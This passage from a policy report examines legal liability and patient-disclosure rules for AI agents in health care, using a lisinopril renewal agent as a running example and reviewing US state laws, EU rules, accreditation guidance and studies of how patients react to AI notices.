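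Developers have had more protection. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so there was no final judgment on whether the chatbot was a product. Drug and device makers can also often meet their duty to warn by warning the physician, but that defense is weaker if no physician decides whether to prescribe.

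FDA clearance would probably not protect the developer either. The Supreme Court has held that approval through the agency's strictest process blocks many lawsuits under state law, but that the lighter 510(k) clearance generally does not. UpDoc's product went through the lighter process. The discussion paper also raises the idea of comparing a device with a median clinician, but Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how that benchmark would fit with legal accountability. An agent might match the median clinician over 10,000 renewals and still make one error that no careful clinician would have made.

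Some states prevent defendants from avoiding liability by blaming the AI. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and argue that someone else shares the fault. Under Utah's statute, defendants likewise cannot excuse an unlawful statement by saying that generative AI made it.

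The most relevant rulings come from lawsuits against insurers. A class action accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm instead of medical professionals to deny care to older patients. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most claims but let those for breach of contract continue, because the plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court has not found that UnitedHealth broke this promise, but the ruling suggests that a company that advertises human review may have to prove that it happened. Federal law on employee benefits limits what many other patients can recover after a wrongful denial, often to the value of the denied benefit.

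Contracts can shift much of this burden between companies. A vendor's terms may require a clinician to verify every output, which lets the vendor blame the hospital when nobody did. Hospitals should compare such a clause with the sales presentation, because if the agent saves time only when physicians skip verification, the hospital is paying for savings it can get only by breaching the contract. The contract may also cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $100,000 and a patient wins $2 million, the hospital may have to pay the other $1.9 million. An indemnity clause, in which the vendor promises to cover claims that its product causes, shifts the cost back to the vendor if it has the money or insurance to pay.

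These terms do not bind a patient who never signed them. Patients are at greater risk from terms they accept directly, like the disclaimers that Utah officials objected to in Doctronic's case. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a waiver of liability for negligent medical care, and California's Supreme Court refused to do so in 1963. But arbitration clauses are easier to enforce, and a liability cap of a few hundred dollars can deter a lawyer from taking the case even if a court would not uphold it.

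The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such terms much less useful. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a company cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. The liability of hospitals and physicians will still depend on national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

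### The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance

American hospitals also answer to accreditors. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend formal governance, checks for risk and bias, local testing and continued monitoring, staff training, protection of data, and confidential reporting of safety events. They also recommend telling patients when AI directly affects their care and obtaining consent where appropriate.

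The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it. It lets each hospital choose among prior approval, sampling and other forms of review. Its practical force may come from negligence law, since a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. It is also broader than AB 3030 in one respect, because its recommendation to inform patients still applies after a clinician has read the message.

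### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Human role | Notice to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support exemption | Software advises a health professional | Professional can review the basis independently | None |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer reviews medical necessity | Licensed professional decides any denial, delay or change | No individual notice |
| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | Clinical function that requires a license | Licensed professional performs it | None |
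| California AB 3030 | AI-generated message about a patient's health | Optional, but review before sending removes the notice | AI notice and how to reach a human |
| Illinois therapy law | AI in psychotherapy | Professional conducts therapy and approves plans | Written notice and consent for recorded sessions |
| Texas SB 1188 | AI helps with diagnosis or treatment | Practitioner reviews AI-created records | Yes, even after review |
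| Texas HB 149 | AI used in relation to care | None specified | By the first day of service, later in emergencies |
| Utah generative AI statute | High-risk conversation in a licensed service | None specified | At the start |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk system | Trained people who can override and stop it | Only for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
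| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI interacts directly with a person | None specified | By the first interaction, unless obvious |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision made solely by automated means | Human available to reconsider it | Information about the logic, usually with explicit consent for health data |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (voluntary) | AI in a health organization | Local governance and monitoring | When AI directly affects care |

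## Whether patients should be told, and how

A California clinic can comply with AB 3030 and still leave a patient believing that a person wrote six of the agent's ten messages. In Utah, Doctronic has to tell patients that it uses AI, but not whether a physician will read their request. These rules set a minimum, so a clinic has to decide whether to tell patients more, and if so, what and when.

Health care leaders have not settled whether to tell patients when AI is involved in their care. In September, Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the chief executive of the online care company K Health and a cardiologist at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, debated the question in Bruce's *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* describes a similar discussion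 at UC San Diego Health about AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Members of the health system's AI governance committee pointed out that clinicians already use other shortcuts and that mentioning AI might worry patients, but they decided to tell patients.

### Reasons to tell patients

A physician has to tell patients what is material to a decision about treatment. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, some American states define "material" as what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others define it as what a reasonable patient would consider significant. The lisinopril patient should hear about the risk of a swollen airway under either standard. Whether they should also hear that software decided on the renewal may depend on the state, because if most physicians don't mention such software, the physician standard requires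 little disclosure of it.

Under the patient standard, surveys of public attitudes count as evidence. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites surveys in which 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI, and 63 percent said it was very true that they would want to know. But according to Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke thinks current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. The case for telling patients is therefore mainly ethical, except where a specific statute applies.

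Agreeing to a drug is also different from agreeing to the software. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates consent to the treatment from whether the AI's role matters to that decision and whether the clinic may lawfully process the patient's data. A patient could want lisinopril and not mind an agent renewing it, but object to a vendor keeping a record of the conversation.

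Another reason to tell patients is that they may find out later. UC San Diego's leaders argued that an AI-assisted reply can stand out because it does not sound like the patient's usual doctor. As Patient Safety Learning quotes them, patients might then question "the authenticity of the replies", which could damage their trust in the doctor. This prediction is plausible, but testing it would require comparing patients who learned of the AI beforehand with patients who discovered it afterward.

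Patients who know about the AI may also catch its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that they are better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice. In a prescription renewal, for example, if a hospital stopped the patient's lisinopril and the agent cannot see the discharge summary, the patient may be the only person in the conversation who knows. The words "AI helps with renewals" would not prompt them to mention it, so they need to know that the agent cannot see hospital records.

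### Reasons to tell them less

Clinicians do not tell patients about most of the tools they use. In a focus group reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should need permission to use a particular type of suture, and whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose looking something up. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* similarly compared his physician to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about, but another participant wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

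*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* argues that AI differs from ordinary tools because it is harder to explain, its benefits are less consistently proven, and it usually prompts an action the clinician did not ask about. Some older risk scores share these features, so they don't fully separate AI from earlier tools. A simpler difference is that an agent may renew a prescription without any clinician deciding on that case, whereas a surgeon both chooses the suture and ties it. A patient who assumes that a physician decided is wrong about who is treating them, which is more serious than not knowing which tool the physician used.

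A related argument is that patients consent implicitly once AI becomes a standard part of care. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* objects that AI became standard partly because hospitals used it without asking. It is also hard to see how people can implicitly accept something they don't know about. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults in which 46 percent were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 37 percent thought none had.

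The objection about overload is harder to answer. Patients already sign forms about billing, privacy and treatment before they see anyone. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* notes that patients rarely read or understand these forms, and must accept them or go without care at that clinic. Adding a paragraph about AI would probably change nothing, and could even make patients less likely to notice a warning that matters.

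Disclosure may also lead patients to refuse an agent that would have helped them. A patient with a week of tablets left might reject the agent because of a news story about a different chatbot, and then run out. But such a refusal is unfounded only if the agent is at least as good as the alternative. Since many clinical agents have no peer-reviewed evaluation, a cautious patient may be judging the evidence correctly.

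Finally, a notice can shift responsibility to the patient. The bioethicists Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London argue that consent cannot replace rigorous standards for safety, effectiveness and fairness, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. In their view, a health system has to meet those standards before it asks which choices belong to the patient. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" leaves the checking to the patient, but the lisinopril patient cannot check whether the agent found the right potassium result.

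### What happened when patients learned who wrote a message

Several of these arguments depend on how patients react. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues tested this at Duke University's health system in late 2023 (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). They invited 2,511 members of a volunteer patient committee, and 1,455 responded.

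Each person read up to three invented exchanges, one a week, about a routine refill, a side effect, and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. The researchers randomly labeled each reply as written by a human, labeled it as written by AI, or left it unlabeled, regardless of who had written it. The 18 combinations let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

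People preferred the AI-written replies, rating their satisfaction 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale and their sense of being cared for 0.43 points higher. But they rated a reply 0.13 points lower when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22), and 0.09 points lower than when it had no label. 78 percent were satisfied with replies labeled as AI-written, compared with 82 percent for those labeled as human-written.

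Disclosing AI authorship therefore lowered scores by less than using the AI's draft raised them. Since the researchers found no significant interaction between text and label, the two effects can be added. An AI-written reply labeled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labeled as human. The physicians were imitating their usual replies, which tended to be shorter than the AI's, so a physician with more time might have matched the AI's score.

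The label had about the same effect on the refill message as on the message about possible cancer, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Ratings also hardly differed between replies labeled as human and those with no label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that leaves the label off AI-written replies is relying on patients' false belief that a person wrote them.

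The respondents were older and better educated than the committee members who did not reply, and they were reacting to hypothetical messages. Physicians had also checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the experiment shows how a label affects satisfaction but not whether it helps patients notice a mistake.

In a follow-up, 893 people ranked five possible notices. The most popular, with 33 percent of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It was also the shortest, and Duke decided to adopt it. The wording is comfortable partly because it discloses so little. It does not mention AI, and it names the doctor as the writer, which would be misleading if the doctor had only clicked "send". UC San Diego's more informative notice says that software generated part of the message automatically and that a named physician reviewed and edited it.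 That would be false whenever the physician changed nothing, so a clinic should base the wording on what the software records.

### Fuller information and consent to AI note-taking

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied AI scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who said they had experienced the technology. The survey took an hour and paid $30.

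When given a brief description of the scribe, 84 of the patients (81.6 percent) consented, compared with only 57 (55.3 percent) when given details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The difference is large, but the researchers did not assign the descriptions randomly, and they caution that their study cannot establish causes. The longer description also added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them put patients off.

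Concern about data probably accounted for much of the patients' reluctance. Almost all of them thought it important to know how the clinic used the audio, where it went and who could hear it, and 59.2 percent did not want the vendor to have their data. These are reasonable concerns about a recording. If such patients refuse when told more, disclosure has served its purpose, and some of those who agreed after the brief description would not have done so had they known the facts.

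With a scribe in the room, 35.0 percent of patients would also have been less open about mental health, 40.8 percent about sexual health and 51.5 percent about illegal activity. A renewal agent depends heavily on patients' answers, so a similar reaction could make it less safe if, for example, a patient didn't mention heavy drinking. Not telling patients about the AI would avoid this problem, but only by getting them to reveal things they would rather have kept from it.

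Results from real visits are very different from the survey's. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California on more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes. Fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused the scribe when clinics told them about it through signs or a verbal explanation.

Kaiser's figure could mean that patients are comfortable with scribes once they are with a doctor they trust. It could also mean that they did not notice the sign or found it awkward to object. One of the New York physicians asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that patients understood and agreed. A clinic could learn more by asking a sample of patients after the visit what they thought they had accepted.

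### What people want to know

In the June 2026 survey, 72 percent of American adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Yam and colleagues also asked about particular tasks.

| Use of AI | Want their provider to tell them | Do not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
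| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering refills from a pharmacy | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People probably understood "ordering refills" as office work. An agent that questions a patient and decides whether a drug is still safe does something closer to the tasks at the top of the table, so 64 percent may be too low for it.

The survey answers show what people consider relevant, but answering "yes" is easy, and the answers do not show how many people would read the notice or act on it. In other surveys, human review seems to matter most. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) used the same respondents and found that 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Yet in a Gallup poll reported in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions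 tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override them. The mention of a clinician is a likely reason for the gap, though the polls also differed in other ways.

A notice that mentions AI but not the human reviewer leaves out what many patients most want to know. But mentioning a reviewer can reassure patients too much, because clinicians often follow wrong advice from AI.

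Patients also seem to distinguish between renewing a drug and changing it. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 62.9 percent would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. In the June survey, 86 percent of upper-income adults were open to AI for refills, with or without human review, compared with 59 percent of lower-income adults. Supporters of renewal agents hope to reach people who struggle to see a doctor, but many of those people may be among the most reluctant to use an agent.

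### The framework of Mello, Char and Xu

In *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello and her colleagues Char and Xu proposed a way to decide when patients should be told about an AI tool. According to the Greenwall Foundation, the duty to tell them depends on the risk of physical harm and how far patients can act on the information. Even if a tool does not require individual disclosure, Mello and her colleagues want the organization to be open about using it and to include patients in decisions about AI.

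The second factor addresses much of the objection about overload. A hospital patient can do very little with the news that software helped set the nurses' schedule, but it is very useful for the lisinopril patient to know that the agent has no access to hospital records. The table applies the framework to three agents.

| Agent | Risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Suitable disclosure |
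|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Low, unless it decides how soon someone needs care | Ask for another time or phone the clinic | A general notice, and a line at the start of the conversation |
| Drafting messages | Depends on the subject and on how carefully a clinician reads the draft | Question an odd sentence or ask the clinician to confirm it | A line on each message, naming whoever checked it |
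| Renewing prescriptions | Moderate for lisinopril, higher for blood thinners | Correct the medication list, ask for a physician or refuse | An explanation and a choice beforehand, and a notice with each decision |

Scheduling is no longer low-risk, even if the software hasn't changed, once the clinic lets the agent decide whether a caller with chest pain needs an appointment today or next week.

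Mello, Char and Xu wrote about tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was still rare in health care. Applying their framework to an agent that sends prescriptions by itself extends it beyond those tools. Removing the physician from each case increases the risk and makes the patient's own knowledge more important, and both are reasons to tell the patient more.

The framework has two weaknesses when applied to a clinic that uses an agent. First, the clinic partly controls how much patients can do with the information. If it offers no way to renew a prescription without the agent, patients can do less, and the duty to inform them seems to shrink. A better measure of this factor would be the choices the clinic could reasonably offer. Second, the framework's focus on physical harm leaves out privacy, which worried many of the patients in New York.

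*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* similarly recommends simple disclosure for low-risk systems and informed consent for high-risk ones, with a middle level called assent. Kusterbeck, writing about an earlier framework, also considers the burden of consent, since a lengthy process can confuse patients and interfere with their care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* generally recommends telling patients whenever an automated system interacts with them directly, which would require even the scheduling agent to identify itself as AI.

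### Why agents are harder to disclose

A scribe does one job, so a patient can understand it from one sentence. The renewal agent reads the chart, asks questions, makes a decision, sends a prescription and books a test, and the clinic may supervise each step differently. "We use AI to help with renewals" would be true whether the agent only collected answers for a physician or no physician ever saw the case. Yu (2026) therefore argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that patients should know where AI enters their care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control.

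The arrangement can also change after the patient has agreed to it. A patient in Utah might accept Doctronic's AI in January because a physician approves every prescription. If their medication group moves to the next phase in June, the July renewal would reach the pharmacy before any physician had read it, which is not what the patient agreed to. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) recommends describing a tool before a clinician activates it and reassessing it after material changes. The proposal is untested and was made for mental health care, but it suits renewals too.

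A clinic would have to define which changes are "material", because vendors update software constantly and patients can't approve every version. A new notice seems warranted when humans review less of the agent's work, or when the agent takes a new type of action, gains access to new data, or sends data to a different company. A faster model that does the same job under the same supervision would not need one.

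Several AI systems may also work on one request. Hippocratic AI's telephone agent has more than thirty supervising models, and listing them would not help patients. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, warns that consent is weaker when neither patients nor clinicians understand how much such systems decide. It reports proposals to explain the AI's independence during consent and to record exchanges between agents in ordinary language. It makes sense to treat the whole system as one agent when telling patients what it does, although an investigator would need the details of each part.

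Patients are beginning to use their own agents, for example to book appointments. If the clinic's notice appears only in a conversation between two agents, the patient may never see it. The clinic could send a copy directly to the patient before any action that affects their treatment.

### Four ways to give notice

A patient who renews lisinopril every 90 days does so about four times a year. At ten messages per renewal, as in the California example, the agent would send about 40 messages a year.

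| Design | Notices a year | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice on a form or website | 1 | Covers background tools at little cost | Few patients read it, and it may be out of date by the next renewal |
| Notice at each contact | About 40 if every message has one | Patients know when they are dealing with AI | Patients soon stop noticing it |
| Notice at each consequential action | About 4 | Arrives while the patient can still object | Too late to affect the patient's answers |
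| Record the patient can read later | None until the patient looks | Shows which facts the agent used | Takes effort, and may come after the harm |

The third design suits agents particularly well. If a message tells the patient that the prescription has gone to the pharmacy and that a physician will check it tomorrow, the patient has a chance to object before collecting the tablets. Refusing to renew a prescription is also a consequential action, so the patient needs to know that software made the decision and how to ask a person to reconsider it.

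A readable record would show the medicines, test dates and answers the agent relied on. Most patients would never open it, but one who did might notice that a potassium supplement was missing from the list, and a patient who developed a side effect could show the record to another doctor. Xie and colleagues discuss readable logs mainly as a way to trace decisions. A raw log of forty tool calls would be useless to most patients, so the clinic would need a short version in plain language.

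Neither the Duke study nor the New York study compared these designs. The patients and clinicians in New York mostly wanted several chances to get information before a visit. Lawrence and colleagues recommend a notice before the visit and a second conversation during it. For renewals, a clinic could combine a general notice, an explanation at the start of each conversation and a short message with each decision, and keep the record available. The patient would then see about eight notices a year besides the general one, instead of 40.

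### A sample notice for the lisinopril renewal

The following example notice is for a clinic where a physician approves each renewal in advance. It would appear before the agent's first question.

> An AI system is handling your lisinopril renewal. It reads your records at this clinic, asks you some questions and prepares the prescription. It cannot change your dose or start a new medicine. Dr. Lee will check the prescription before it goes to your pharmacy, usually by the end of the next working day. The AI cannot see records from other clinics or hospitals, and it cannot measure your blood pressure. Please tell it if anyone has stopped or changed your medicines, and list any vitamins, supplements or other medicines you buy without a prescription. If you would rather have a nurse handle your renewal, call 555-0100. You will not have to wait longer or pay more. **If your face, lips or tongue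 swell, or you have trouble breathing, call 911 now.**

The second paragraph would have to change with the type of review. If the agent sent prescriptions on its own and physicians checked a sample of one in ten, an honest version would read: "The AI will send your prescription. A doctor checks about one in ten renewals, so a doctor probably won't check yours." If a clinic would be embarrassed to tell patients this, it should reconsider its review process.

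Researchers have tested little of this. The Duke experiment tested the effect of naming AI as a message's author, and participants ranked a notice that named the doctor alongside "automated tools". UC San Diego uses a line about physician review, but using the line does not test its effect. Neither study tested a description of what the AI cannot see, the timing of a physician's check, or the offer of a nurse. The sample notice also omits data storage, which was among the details given to patients in New York when fewer of them agreed. The omission shortens the notice, but a clinic should not use brevity to hide something patients care about. It could add one sentence about who keeps the conversation and link to the rest.

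A clinic could test the notice by randomly giving patients either this version or a one-line label. Besides satisfaction, it should measure outcomes such as how many patients mention a medicine missing from the record, how many ask for a nurse, how many run out of tablets, and how many can correctly explain who will check the prescription. If the longer notice raised the share who mention a missing medicine from 4 to 6 percent, the clinic would need about 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

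### When patients can really refuse

In the June survey, 63 percent of adults wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had. Yu points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that refusing should not lead to unjustified delay or worse care. If the lisinopril patient has seven days of tablets left and the nurse's queue takes two weeks, refusing would mean a week without the drug, which is not a reasonable alternative.

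The clinic also needs enough staff to handle requests from patients who refuse the agent. Suppose it processes 10,000 renewals a month and a nurse needs five minutes for each one without the agent. Nurses would spend about four hours a month on these requests if patients refused as rarely as they did at Kaiser, but about 370 hours if they refused as often as the New York patients did after reading the fuller description. A clinic with only four hours of staff time should watch the refusal rate closely, because it could quickly become unable to keep its promise of no extra wait.

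A clinic can make refusal easier by asking through the patient portal before the appointment, when no doctor is waiting for an answer. It can also let patients accept some uses and refuse others. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health visits. The lisinopril patient could let the agent book the blood test but ask a nurse to decide on the renewal.

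Patients cannot individually refuse some uses of AI. A radiologist quoted by TechRound says that hospitals cannot always exclude individual patients' scans from AI, and that radiologists may never learn what a patient told the referring doctor. When patients cannot opt out, the hospital should explain how it uses AI and not ask for a signature that implies a choice. Patients can still ask for a human to recheck a result.

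For some people, the agent may be the only quick option. A Utah resident with no regular doctor could use Doctronic tonight or wait weeks for an appointment. A pharmacist may be able to supply 30 days of tablets, which would give the patient time to find a clinician, and a notice could mention this. If the pharmacist can't do so, pressing "I agree" shows mainly that the patient needs the drug, so the patient's protection has to come from the agent's testing and supervision.

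Emergencies and incapacity need separate rules. Yu warns that lengthy disclosure can delay urgent treatment, and that unconscious patients, children and people with delirium or cognitive impairment may be unable to exercise these rights themselves. A renewal is rarely that urgent, but a daughter may be answering the agent's questions for a father with dementia. The agent should ask who is answering and give the daughter the notice too. If she does not know whether her father has felt dizzy, the case should go to a nurse who can talk to both of them.
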